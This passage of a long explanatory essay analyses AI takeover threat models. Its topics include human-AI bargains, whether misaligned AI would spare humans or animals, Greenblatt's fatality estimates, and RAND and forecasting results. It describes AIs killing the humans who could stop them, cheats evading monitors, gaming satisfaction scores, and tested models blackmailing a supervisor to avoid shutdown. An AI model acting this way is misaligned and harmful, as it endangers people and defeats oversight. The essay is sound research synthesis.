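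Alexander and Simon also think such a guarantee could make people safer. An AI that expects only a temporary pause and a fair hearing may be better off accepting the pause than resisting. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of the models it releases for at least as long as the company exists, so storing them is evidently affordable.

But an AI may care about its goal more than its existence. Alexander and Simon write that a suspended system loses no future opportunities, which seems wrong about an AI with rivals. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips loses a great deal if it wakes after ten years to find that another AI controls all the steel. They also suggest that retraining could serve as treatment for a dangerous AI, as courts can order psychiatric treatment for people. They accept that this would be controversial and want courts to examine it closely. But retraining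 could be worse than staying switched off for an AI that wants to protect its goal.

The guarantee might not cover the AIs that matter most here. Alexander and Simon's criteria for personhood include acting on moral principles and keeping promises. Alexander and Simon say an AI that couldn't be aligned would probably not meet them, and they expect such an AI to resist its off-switch. The guarantee would do more for an AI that means no harm but fears people will shut it down by mistake. If it knew it would get a hearing and could be restarted, it would have much less reason to strike first.

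### Why keep the bargain after winning?

Suppose humans and an early-stage AI make a deal and both keep it for years, and then the AI becomes dominant. If it no longer gains from trade with people and has no reason to fear them, it has lost both of its reasons to keep the deal. Salib and Goldstein's proposal excludes such AIs and covers only those that would take a real risk by fighting. Goldstein's paper on war also sets dominant AIs aside.

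The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about law. He argues that shared laws matter more than shared values, and that humans could live on the income from their property, as retired people do. A rich AI would have its own reason to keep property safe. If there were many AIs of similar strength, each might worry that once they had robbed humans, they would rob the weakest AI next. Humans might also own so little of a much larger economy that robbing them wouldn't be worth the trouble.

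This argument works only if there are several AIs that fear one another, because a single dominant AI would not need courts. Even then, the AIs could agree to protect only their own property, much as some of Soares's commenters expect AIs to make deals that leave humans out. AIs and humans would be easy to tell apart, so an AI could rob humans without making other AIs feel much less secure.

Competition among AIs could also undermine the bargain. In the mutualism paper's model, AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, so those that leave something for humans multiply more slowly. Suppose honest AIs leave humans 10% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the cheats and confiscate 30% of what they have. A cheat then expects to lose 15%, which is more than the 10% it saves by leaving humans nothing, so the cheats don't take over. If the cheats get better at hiding and monitors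 catch only a fifth of them, the expected loss falls to 6% and the cheats do take over. Humans couldn't easily monitor AIs far more capable than themselves. If other AIs did the monitoring, humans would depend on those AIs caring what happened to humans.

A bargain that eventually failed could still be worth making. Ten years of peace would give people time to learn how to build AIs that care about them, and how to check that they do. But the AI could use the same ten years to build robots so that it no longer needed people.

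## Would a misaligned AI be worse for humans than for other species?

An AI has no reason to bargain with orangutans, because it doesn't need their work and they can't switch it off, retrain it or build a rival to it. If an early-stage AI fears humans because they can do these things, it seems to follow that it endangers humans more than orangutans. But an AI could also destroy the orangutans' forest without considering them, and it might come to care about humans as it never would about orangutans. Few writers compare the species directly. Most discuss either what an AI would do to people or what would happen to nature, so much of the comparison has to be inferred from arguments made for other purposes.

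The answer also depends on what "worse" means. *What AI could mean for animals* puts the number of wild birds, mammals, reptiles, amphibians and fish at about a million billion, or roughly 125,000 for each of the 8 billion humans. If an AI killed everything on Earth, nearly all of its victims would be animals. It is more useful to ask whether a given person is more likely than a given orangutan to die or end up in a terrible state because of the AI.

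### While humans can still fight back

An early-stage AI that decided to attack would target those who could stop it, all of whom are human. Some methods of harming people would leave most other animals unhurt, and an AI that feared only people would have no reason to avoid them. Both points are fairly uncontroversial. The conclusion that wild animals would fare better than humans in such a conflict is an inference, though a natural one.

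Animals can do well where people disappear. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, the authorities moved people out of a large area around the plant, and elk, boar and wolves have flourished there despite the radiation. But wars are often bad for animals. During the civil war in Mozambique, which ended in 1992, soldiers and hungry civilians killed most of the large mammals in Gorongosa National Park. A war between humans and an AI might have the same effect if people ran short of food, or if they used nuclear weapons against the AI's computers.

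Some people would be in nearly the same position as the animals. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the AI risk Q&A site AISafety.info, considers people who already live in remote and harsh places. An AI might not go out of its way to kill them, because they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilisation. Unlike orangutans, they could eventually do that, but it would take generations, and by then the AI would probably have nothing to fear from them.

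Farmed animals would also suffer in the same conflict, even though nobody would be targeting them. Around 40 billion land animals live on farms, according to *What AI could mean for animals*. Many chickens and pigs live in closed sheds and depend on people, or on machines that people maintain, for food, water and fresh air. If their keepers died or fled, a large share of them would die within days.

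### Goals that are about people

The way developers train AIs might also make humans worse off than other species. They train a model on text that people wrote, much of it about people, then adjust it according to how people rate its answers. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AIs, suggests that a misaligned AI might therefore end up with preferences specifically about humans. If the training went slightly wrong, the AI might pursue human approval, or the words people use to express it. It is much less likely to develop preferences about beetles, because the training hardly ever depends on how a beetle reacts.

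Redwood Research thinks this is a small part of the danger. An AI that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of people alive now. One reader of the post expects an AI with such leftovers in its goals to run crude simulations of people who praise its work all day. Such an AI would have no more use for real people than an indifferent one would.

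A near miss is a goal that refers to humans, as its developers intended, but gets something important about them wrong. Brian Tomasik discusses such goals in an essay on slightly misaligned AI, on the site Reducing Suffering. In his simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error turns a plus sign into a minus sign, so the AI works to bring about whatever people consider worst. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, since developers could guard against it with several kinds of checks.

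People do make errors of this kind. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's technical staff about an email that appeared to come from Google. The man who replied meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and so told the aide to follow a link that let hackers into Podesta's account. Tomasik points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

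In his other example, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the minds it builds suffer from severe mental illness. This suffering is a side effect, so there would be far less of it than if the AI were trying to cause it.

A near miss could also involve people who are already alive. Suppose developers want an AI to keep people safe and contented, and train it to raise the score people give when it asks how satisfied they are. Once the AI is much more capable, it discovers that it can get perfect scores by controlling the answers. It keeps each person in a small room, free from injury and disease, and alters their brain so that they say "ten out of ten" whenever it asks. Unlike the sponsor in Bostrom's electrode example, who would be happy, these people might be miserable, and the AI would have no reason to find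 out because their misery wouldn't lower the score.

### Worse than indifference

An indifferent AI might kill this man or ignore him, but it would have no reason to keep him in the room. The AI that wants his score would have a reason, even once humans were no longer a threat. It would also stop him from killing himself, because he couldn't give scores if he were dead. If it wanted the highest possible total, it would want more people to give scores, and it could end up keeping far more than 8 billion people in rooms. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "suffering risks" for outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, and distinguishes them from extinction.

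Whether a near miss is worse than death depends on how bad the resulting state is, how long it lasts and how many people are in it. Someone who would rather live in the room than die should prefer the faulty AI to one that would kill him, and some people might even accept the electrodes.

Tomasik infers that the chance of a near miss peaks when developers partly succeed in teaching an AI human values. The chance would be close to zero if nobody tried, because the AI would end up with some unrelated goal such as making paperclips, and it would be zero if developers succeeded completely. He therefore thinks more work on alignment could raise or lower the chance, depending on which side of the peak we are on. He doesn't recommend doing less of that work, because it has large benefits, but he thinks research aimed specifically at avoiding near misses would do more good than a general increase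 or decrease.

He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than other failures. The AI that builds mentally ill minds might understand people well enough to avoid creating anyone in the worst kinds of agony. An AI that only wanted paperclips would not try to avoid this, and might simulate people in terrible pain if that taught it something useful. Other AIs might misunderstand what makes a being conscious, and so create fewer beings that can suffer.

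The flipped sign matters most to Tomasik's argument. He supposes that the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposes suffering can then do only a little good, because there is little suffering to remove. The same AI with the sign of its goal flipped could multiply suffering a million times. If the chance of a flip is more than one in a million, the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. It depends on a probability that nobody can estimate, and a developer who checked the sign carefully might make the chance far smaller than one in a million.

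Near misses can harm animals as well. Some Buddhists free animals that are about to die, as an act of mercy. Hunters now trap animals so that people can buy and release them, and often trap the same animals again. This trade exists only because people care about animals. Tomasik also imagines a campaigner who persuades a woman to care about animal suffering. She concludes that wild animals lead such miserable lives that there should be less wilderness, which horrifies him. An AI that had learned to care about animals might reach the same conclusion and be able to act on it.

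Developers seldom try to teach AIs to care about animals. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, wrote in March 2026 that a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI had found only two that mentioned animal welfare. (Anthropic has since added a reference to it in the document that describes how its model Claude should behave.) An AI is unlikely to have a nearly correct goal about creatures that its developers left out, so this neglect gives animals some protection from near misses, but none from an AI that has a use for their habitat.

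### Burning forests and blocking the sun

The main objection to the idea that humans would fare worse is that an AI could rapidly expand the factories, power plants and computing under its control without distinguishing between humans and other species.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that living things contain a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but says he hasn't done the calculation for years. The figure seems roughly right for land. Plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land. Dry plant matter is about half carbon and releases about 18 million joules per kilogram when burned. That averages about 110 million joules per square metre of land, compared with about 15 million joules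 of sunlight reaching each square metre of ground in an average day.

So the true figure is probably nearer seven than ten, but either one makes the gain look small. An AI that burned every forest and meadow on Earth would get about as much energy as the sun delivers to the land in a week. Soares replies that a completely indifferent AI can take the sunlight and burn the forests as well, as long as the forests yield more energy than it takes to harvest them. That is correct, but even a weak reason to keep the forests might outweigh such a small gain.

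His argument about the sun involves far more energy. An AI might surround the sun with collectors, forming a Dyson sphere, or take it apart for fuel. Everything on Earth that depends on sunlight would then freeze, even if the AI never touched a tree or a person. In his comment on the post, Christiano considers it more plausible that the by-products of very fast industrial growth would wreck the Earth's climate, and he thinks this danger is much more important.

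### How industry could overheat the planet

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe one way this could happen. Their paper is about planets that host technological species and doesn't discuss AI, but the physics is the same whoever runs the factories. Nearly all the energy that a machine uses ends up as heat. If the energy comes from nuclear or fossil fuel, that heat is an addition to what the planet receives from the sun, and the surface warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. In their model the warming is

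Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q* / (*S*(1 − *A*)))^(1/4) − 1],

where *T*₀ is the surface temperature without the extra heat, *Q* is the extra heat per square metre, *S* is the strength of the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, and *A* is the share of it that the planet reflects.

Heat from human energy use now adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. But if energy use grows by about 1% a year, Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

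An economy of robots that built more robots might grow much faster than that. By the paper's formula, warming the planet by 10°C from its present temperature takes about 35 watts per square metre, nearly 900 times what human energy use adds today. Warming on that scale would probably make large parts of the tropics too hot for people and other big mammals to survive outdoors. Energy use would reach that level in about 680 years if it grew 1% a year, and in less than ten if it doubled every year. Even if machines gave off only a tenth of the heat for the same work, the warming would be delayed by about 230 years at 1% growth, and by little more than three years if energy use doubled annually.

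The model is simple and doesn't show whether an AI would expand so far on Earth. Heat causes problems for computers too, so an AI would have its own reasons to slow down or move its factories into space, although electronics can work at temperatures that would kill any mammal. Solar panels add much less heat than reactors, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. But they need land, and in Critch and Tsimerman's story they replace farms. The machine economy in that story also gives off pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines. It would presumably poison local wildlife too, although the story is only about people.

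### Would nature continue without us?

In *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI, at least nature will continue, right?*, an article for AISafety.info, the pseudonymous writer plex (2024) argues that we shouldn't expect nature to outlive us. Plants and animals could reclaim the cities after a nuclear war because the bombs would have stopped falling, but after an AI takeover the AI would still be there, using the sunlight and matter that living things need far more capably than they do. It might strip the entire planet, since most of the Earth's material is locked beneath a thin usable surface. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly describes the most likely outcome as an AI that consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. If so, the same use of resources would kill both humans and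 other species.

The argument is convincing about a dominant AI that wants as many resources as it can get and doesn't care about life. It is less convincing about an early-stage AI that kills people to win. Such an AI might destroy humanity and then break down because it lacked a part that only humans could make. Forests would then grow back over its data centres, as in the comforting picture. An AI with a modest goal might also stop expanding once it felt safe from interference. These are the cases in which a misaligned AI would clearly be worse for humans than for wild animals, and they are most likely if the AI attacks early, while it still sees people as a threat.

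Other species would not all suffer equally from industrial expansion. Bacteria live in rock kilometres below the ground and could survive heat that killed every animal on the surface. Orangutans would probably die sooner than people, who can build shelters and cool them. So even if expansion eventually killed all humans, it might kill wild animals first.

### Care for humans and for nobody else

An AI that pays attention to humans might come to care about them as well as fear them. Christiano sees many plausible ways an AI could care a little, positively or negatively, about a civilisation that created it, that it had dealt with, and that had seemed likely to matter. Other species, such as eels, don't have this relationship with an AI. The same features of training that make a near miss more likely to involve humans also make humans more likely to benefit if the AI learns something close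 to what its developers wanted.

Slight care, a very small but non-zero preference for keeping humans alive, could therefore leave humans better off than other species. A dominant AI would need very few resources to spare humans, but it would need more to keep the Earth fit to live on than to keep people alive somewhere. Redwood Research concludes that an AI with slight care might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while it kept people in a shelter. Keeping only digital copies of their minds might take even fewer resources. The people in the shelter might ask the AI to save some animals, and it might agree, since a few thousand would need little room. Those animals' species would survive, but nearly all the animals now alive would die.

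Even an AI that cared a lot about people might do little for animals. Eckerström Liedholm expects an AI trained on human writing and ratings to take on roughly the attitudes of an average person, who accepts factory farming and rarely thinks about suffering in the wild. He estimates a 30% or so chance that artificial general intelligence will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. But he sets a higher standard for animals. Humans need only be no worse off than today, while animals' lives must become meaningfully better and contain more good experiences than bad, so a future that changed nothing for either group would meet only the human standard.

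*I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* argues that human and animal fates are more closely linked, because the alignment methods most likely to work are also most likely to benefit animals. Methods that are worse for animals are more likely to work for a while and then fail, which would kill humans too. So AI would tend to be good for everyone or bad for everyone. But the post adds that most research goes into the less promising methods, so if humans survive, there is a good chance that animals' interests will have been left out.

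An AI's care for animals would not always be good for people either. *What AI could mean for animals* estimates that there are about 10 billion billion wild insects, crustaceans and other arthropods, or more than a billion for each human. An AI that valued each of them at a billionth of a person would give them more total weight than humanity. Eckerström Liedholm discusses the worry that such an AI might accept the death of every human as a minor harm if it improved the lives of copepods, which are tiny crustaceans. This AI would be worse for humans than for other species even if it never saw anyone as a threat. He opposes building anything so extreme and would prefer that developers give animals some weight, but not enough to outweigh humans.

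### Farmed animals without farmers

Farmed animals, unlike wild ones, depend on people to breed them and would mostly disappear if people stopped. Soares says one big reason we still keep cows is that we can't yet turn their matter into something more useful to us. Once we can grow meat without the animal, he expects the number of cows might fall sharply, as the number of horses did. An AI doesn't eat, so a takeover would probably end animal farming unless the AI kept farms to feed surviving humans.

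Whether the end of animal farming would be bad for the animals is as much a moral question as a factual one. A chicken raised for meat lives for only about six weeks, so ending farming would shorten the lives of chickens now alive by a few weeks at most, and no more would be born into the same conditions. People who think life in a crowded shed is worse than no life can regard this as a gain for chickens, however terrible the takeover was for humans. But Eckerström Liedholm finds it plausible that advanced AI under human control would eventually make animal farming obsolete too, by making cheap substitutes for meat. In that case a takeover would only end farming sooner.

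An AI that was almost aligned might instead be worse for other species than for humans. If it learned that people should go on living as they do now, including eating meat, and never let their habits change, it could keep factory farms running long after people would have closed them.

A similar disagreement affects the comparison with wild animals. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that the value of preventing human extinction depends partly on how we would die out, because some causes would also destroy the rest of nature and others would not. People who think wild animals suffer more than they enjoy their lives might see the end of all life on Earth as an improvement. Eckerström Liedholm thinks it somewhat more likely than not that wild lives contain more bad than good, but he is very uncertain. Most conservationists would reject this way of thinking. The table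 below therefore gives the likely effects on each group, and leaves open whether it is bad for a chicken or a mouse never to be born.

| Situation | Humans | Wild animals | Farmed animals | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **During a conflict** | The AI may kill those who could stop it, and perhaps many others. | Most could survive, unless the fighting destroys their habitat or hungry people hunt them. | Many die when their keepers die or flee. | Good arguments that only humans would be targets. The effects on animals are inference. |
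| **Under industrial expansion** | Most or all die as a by-product, unless the AI limits its growth or protects them. | Most or all die, perhaps before humans do. | Farming ends, and any animals left die with the rest. | Firm physics in Balbi and Lingam. It is speculative that an AI would expand so far on Earth. |
| **Under slight care for humans** | They survive, possibly in a shelter. | Most die if expansion continues. The AI may keep a few. | Few remain, unless the AI keeps farms to feed people. | A plausible argument from Redwood Research about humans and the biosphere, without direct evidence. The rest is inference. |
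| **Under a near miss** | They stay alive in a state they would reject, which could be worse than death. | As under industrial expansion, unless the faulty goal includes them. | Farming probably ends, but could continue indefinitely if the goal preserves present human habits. | Weak. It depends on thought experiments, and Tomasik has no firm view on how near misses compare with other failures. |

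## Does the danger to human lives fall as the AI grows stronger?

An AI that can only just defeat humans may have to kill a great many of them to win, while a much stronger one might win without killing anyone, so some people who have thought about takeover expect weaker AIs to be deadlier. But a stronger AI would still have people in its power afterwards, and whether they lived would depend on what it valued.

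An AI can also be too weak to take over. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes today's systems as too weak. To take over, they would have to get much better at several things, including planning far ahead on their own and resisting shutdown. Such systems can do damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, but one that went to war with humanity would lose.

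### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

In his 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano writes that a weak AI might kill people because it can't otherwise be sure they are harmless, or because it threatens them to make them back down and then carries out the threat. A very powerful AI has neither reason to kill them. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep its chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

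Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's September 2025 notes on deaths from an AI takeover, agrees that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would be less confident of winning without doing so. He adds that this danger may outlast the takeover, because humans would still slightly threaten an AI that had won most of the power but not all of it, and killing most of them might make it more secure.

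Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of taking over if it is willing to kill on a huge scale, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Being willing to kill then raises its chance by 20 percentage points. For a stronger AI, the two chances might be 99% and 98%. A dominant AI would have almost the same chance either way, so killing would barely help it take over.

Killing people might also lower a weak AI's chances of winning. Greenblatt points out that an AI that spares people may find it easier to keep human allies for a while, and a weak AI probably needs people to run its power stations. So a weaker AI is deadlier only if killing people would remove more opponents than it created.

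The argument is also about how many people die in a takeover, and weak AIs would seldom complete one. Suppose a weak AI has a 10% chance of success and would kill 40% of people if it succeeded, while a strong one has a 90% chance and would kill 10%. Counting only deaths from successful takeovers, the weak AI would kill an average of 4% of people per attempt and the strong one 9%. But failed attempts can kill people too, and if each one kills 10%, the averages become 13% for the weak AI and 10% for the strong one. Whether weaker AIs are more dangerous overall may therefore depend mostly on how much harm they do when their attempts fail.

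### The price of sparing everyone

Once an AI has won, industrial expansion becomes the main danger, since it could make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product. To spare people, the AI would have to build shelters for them or postpone the expansion until they were safe. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

The AI would lose some resources through such a delay, because the universe is expanding and slowly carrying distant galaxies out of reach. If that takes something like 10 billion years, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 120 billion. This is within the range in Christiano's comment, which guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Greenblatt thinks that even preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources.

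If sparing humans takes so small a share of an AI's resources, slight care could be enough to save people. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies would spend far more than that on things such as preserving the environment or respecting gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would therefore matter more than the resources an AI could gain by killing everyone.

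The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because $100 is a small amount as well as a small share, while a trillionth of the stars within reach is a large number. If the AI can reach a few billion galaxies with about 100 billion stars each, a trillionth of them is several hundred million stars. A reader of Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses 1 point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use as it likes. It would lose 8 billion points by killing all 8 billion people, and gain as many from 8 million stars. The reader offers this as an example of an AI that would spare us, but even by Christiano's lowest estimate it would have to give up several hundred million stars to do so, so it would let everyone die. The AI would save people only if its care for them grew with its wealth, like the giving of a donor who always gives away the same share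 of her income.

If an AI cared only slightly about people, that would do almost nothing to protect them while it was still fighting them. An AI that would give up a billionth of what it hoped to win to keep people alive would accept a month's delay. But it wouldn't let its chance of winning fall from 60% to 40%, because it would lose, on average, a fifth of everything it hoped to win. It would hold back only if human survival were worth more to it than that fifth. Greenblatt likewise thinks that only a strong motive, such as one of the AI's top priorities, could greatly reduce the deaths during a takeover.

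### Ways for slight care to fail

An AI might care slightly about something like humans without caring about the humans who are alive. In his reply to Christiano, Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". But he expects it to build an improved copy, and he doesn't count that as sparing us. He compares this to people who set out to preserve the environment and then change it to suit their own tastes, perhaps by ending the suffering of wild animals. They might be proud of the result even if little of the original wilderness was left.

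The AI might also be impatient. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of the value it expects, roughly 100 million times the loss to a patient AI. Caring slightly about humans wouldn't be enough to make it accept that loss. However, as Greenblatt points out, impatient AIs are less likely to take over, partly because they are more likely to accept a deal with humans.

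An AI could lose much more by saving people if it is competing with another AI. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double in size every month, and one pauses its growth for a month to move people into shelters. Its rival is then twice its size. If they divide the available resources in proportion to their size, the AI that paused gets a third instead of a half. It loses a sixth of all the resources, even though the delay hardly affects the total. Christiano considers a conflict of this kind the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

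The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to stop for the same month, but they would have to trust each other and consider humans when making the agreement. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, this danger is small. Otherwise, even AIs that are safe from humans could kill them to keep up with one another. An AI's strength therefore makes it less dangerous to people only if it is also much stronger than every other AI.

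Finally, an AI might care slightly about humans but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely handle very small priorities well when these are largely unrelated to the rest of their work, even if they would have to give up very little to do so. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

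### A rough estimate of the dead

Greenblatt also estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He warns that these are "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent in ways they would consider at least about as bad as dying. He counts a takeover as causing extinction only if it leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

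He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs care at least slightly about keeping humans alive, and a 20% chance that slight care isn't enough, for reasons such as impatience or a race. This leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%, that slight care exists and does its job. He then allows for a 30% chance that the AIs care much more than slightly, and for the possibility that they don't want to expand quickly. His result is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds two other causes:

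| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Industrial expansion** | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, counting extinction. About 30% of people die on average. |
| **AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically** | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths. |
| **The takeover itself** | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone. |

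The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds about 26% (0.75 × 35%). The total expected death toll is therefore roughly 50% of people. This figure averages outcomes that range from almost no deaths to extinction, so it isn't a prediction that half of humanity would die.

The last row comes closest to measuring the danger from an AI that sees humans as a threat, although it also covers deaths in failed takeovers. It accounts for only about a fifth of the extinction risk but a much larger share of the deaths. On Greenblatt's numbers, a struggle for power would kill an average of 25% of people in the 85% of cases where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. That is about 21% of people overall, compared with about 30% for industrial expansion.

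His numbers have changed over time. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover and, if they did, a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone, which made extinction about 33% likely. When another commenter asked why the first figure was so high, he lowered it to about a third, and he later edited the comment to make it 20%. Rough guesses can be expected to change this much, which is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 15% and 25%.

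### Would the AI care at all?

The estimate depends most on the 85% chance that the AI would care slightly about people. The reader who described the AI that counts stars puts that chance at 10–15% at most. Greenblatt expects AIs with no motive to spare people to kill everyone through industrial expansion. If that is right and the chance of slight care is only 15%, extinction is about 85% likely from this cause alone, or slightly less if some AIs don't want to expand. Much of the disagreement over whether a takeover would kill everyone is therefore about how likely an AI is to care slightly.

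The reader argues that making an AI care about humans for their own sake would take a lot of success in alignment, and that an AI aligned that well wouldn't take over. So if an AI does take over, it probably doesn't care about us. This is a good reason to lower the 85%. But the argument assumes that an AI that cares about people would also obey them, and it might not. An AI could care a little about people and still take over because it cared more about something else, just as people who feel sorry for animals still clear forests for farmland.

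Most of the reader's 10–15% comes from the possibility that aliens would offer the AI something in exchange for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt also takes this possibility seriously, as well as acausal trade, in which agents that never make contact cooperate because each predicts what the other would do in return. He thinks even a few such agents might be enough, since sparing humans would take so few of the AI's resources. The reader doubts that many aliens would care about humans in particular if they could have a trillion other happy beings instead. Nobody can test these ideas, and they have little to do with how developers train an AI.

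Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die. In a *Time* magazine article quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, Yudkowsky writes that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit about us is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. But he tells Christiano that he hasn't thought much about what would happen to people in detail, and that he isn't confident they wouldn't get a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. Christiano thinks the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths is closer to 50% than 99%, and considers even 10% unacceptable.

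Forecasts of extinction from AI often include the chance that no takeover happens, so they aren't comparable with Greenblatt's 25%, which assumes a takeover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Someone who accepted Greenblatt's 25%, and thought AI could cause extinction only through a takeover, would have to put the chance of a takeover in that decade at 40% or more to reach a 10% chance of extinction from AI alone.

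### Could an AI kill everyone?

All these estimates assume that an AI could kill everyone if it had a reason to. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined that assumption in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes its findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They came to think that human extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, but they couldn't rule it out.

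Human extinction is hard to cause partly because there are so many people. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems it needed, and could get people's help while hiding its purpose. It would also have to keep operating without human support to finish the task after society collapsed. An early-stage AI that depends on human industry doesn't meet this last condition. Vermeer adds that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but that finding doesn't cover industrial expansion, because the team studied threats that people already recognise, such as nuclear war.

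Forecasters have made a similar objection. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), estimated the chances of various disasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, but only a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Both groups therefore thought AI was much more likely to cause a catastrophe with survivors than to cause extinction. The forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what people using the same methods would predict today.

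Several teams in the tournament thought extinction unlikely because people in remote places would be no threat to an AI. According to one team, about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another team compared people in remote places to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate. The teams seem to be right that an AI would have no reason to fear these people.

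But people might die even if the AI didn't fear them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* replies that survivors would still have to live with the side effects of the AI's industry, which would eventually reach even the Sahara if it kept doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that participants rated AI the most likely cause of humanity falling to fewer than 5,000 people, and suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately look for survivors. A comment on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI in control of humanity could take as long as it liked.

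The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's final median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, including permanent collapse as well as extinction, was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of their main remaining disagreements was whether killing every human would still be difficult for an advanced AI. But the groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction and the loss of half the population, would happen within the next thousand years. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon an AI could do such things.

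An AI that fears humans has its strongest reason to kill while people can still stop it. But it has reason to kill only some of them, so it could cause an enormous number of deaths without coming close to causing extinction. By the time it could reach the last village in the Sahara, it would have no need to fear the people there. Their survival would then depend on whether it cared slightly about them, or at least stopped building before the resulting heat reached them.

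## Do today's AI systems act as if humans were a threat to them?

Today's AI systems are too weak to take over, but researchers can still test how they act when a human is about to switch them off. In the most relevant experiment, AI models blackmailed the man who was going to replace them.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The experiment comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic had described the behaviour a month earlier in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of that model. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card's description in a blog post, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, and notes that the later study covered 16 models.

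*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model can read a fictional company's emails and infer from them that a supervisor plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The researchers had closed off the ethical ways of preventing the shutdown, so the model could either accept it or blackmail the supervisor over the affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs (Mao, 2026, *Existential Indifference*). In Anthropic's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often and GPT-4.1 in 80% of runs, while a few other models seldom did.

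These figures don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the experiments as stress tests, which are designed to find the point at which something breaks. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

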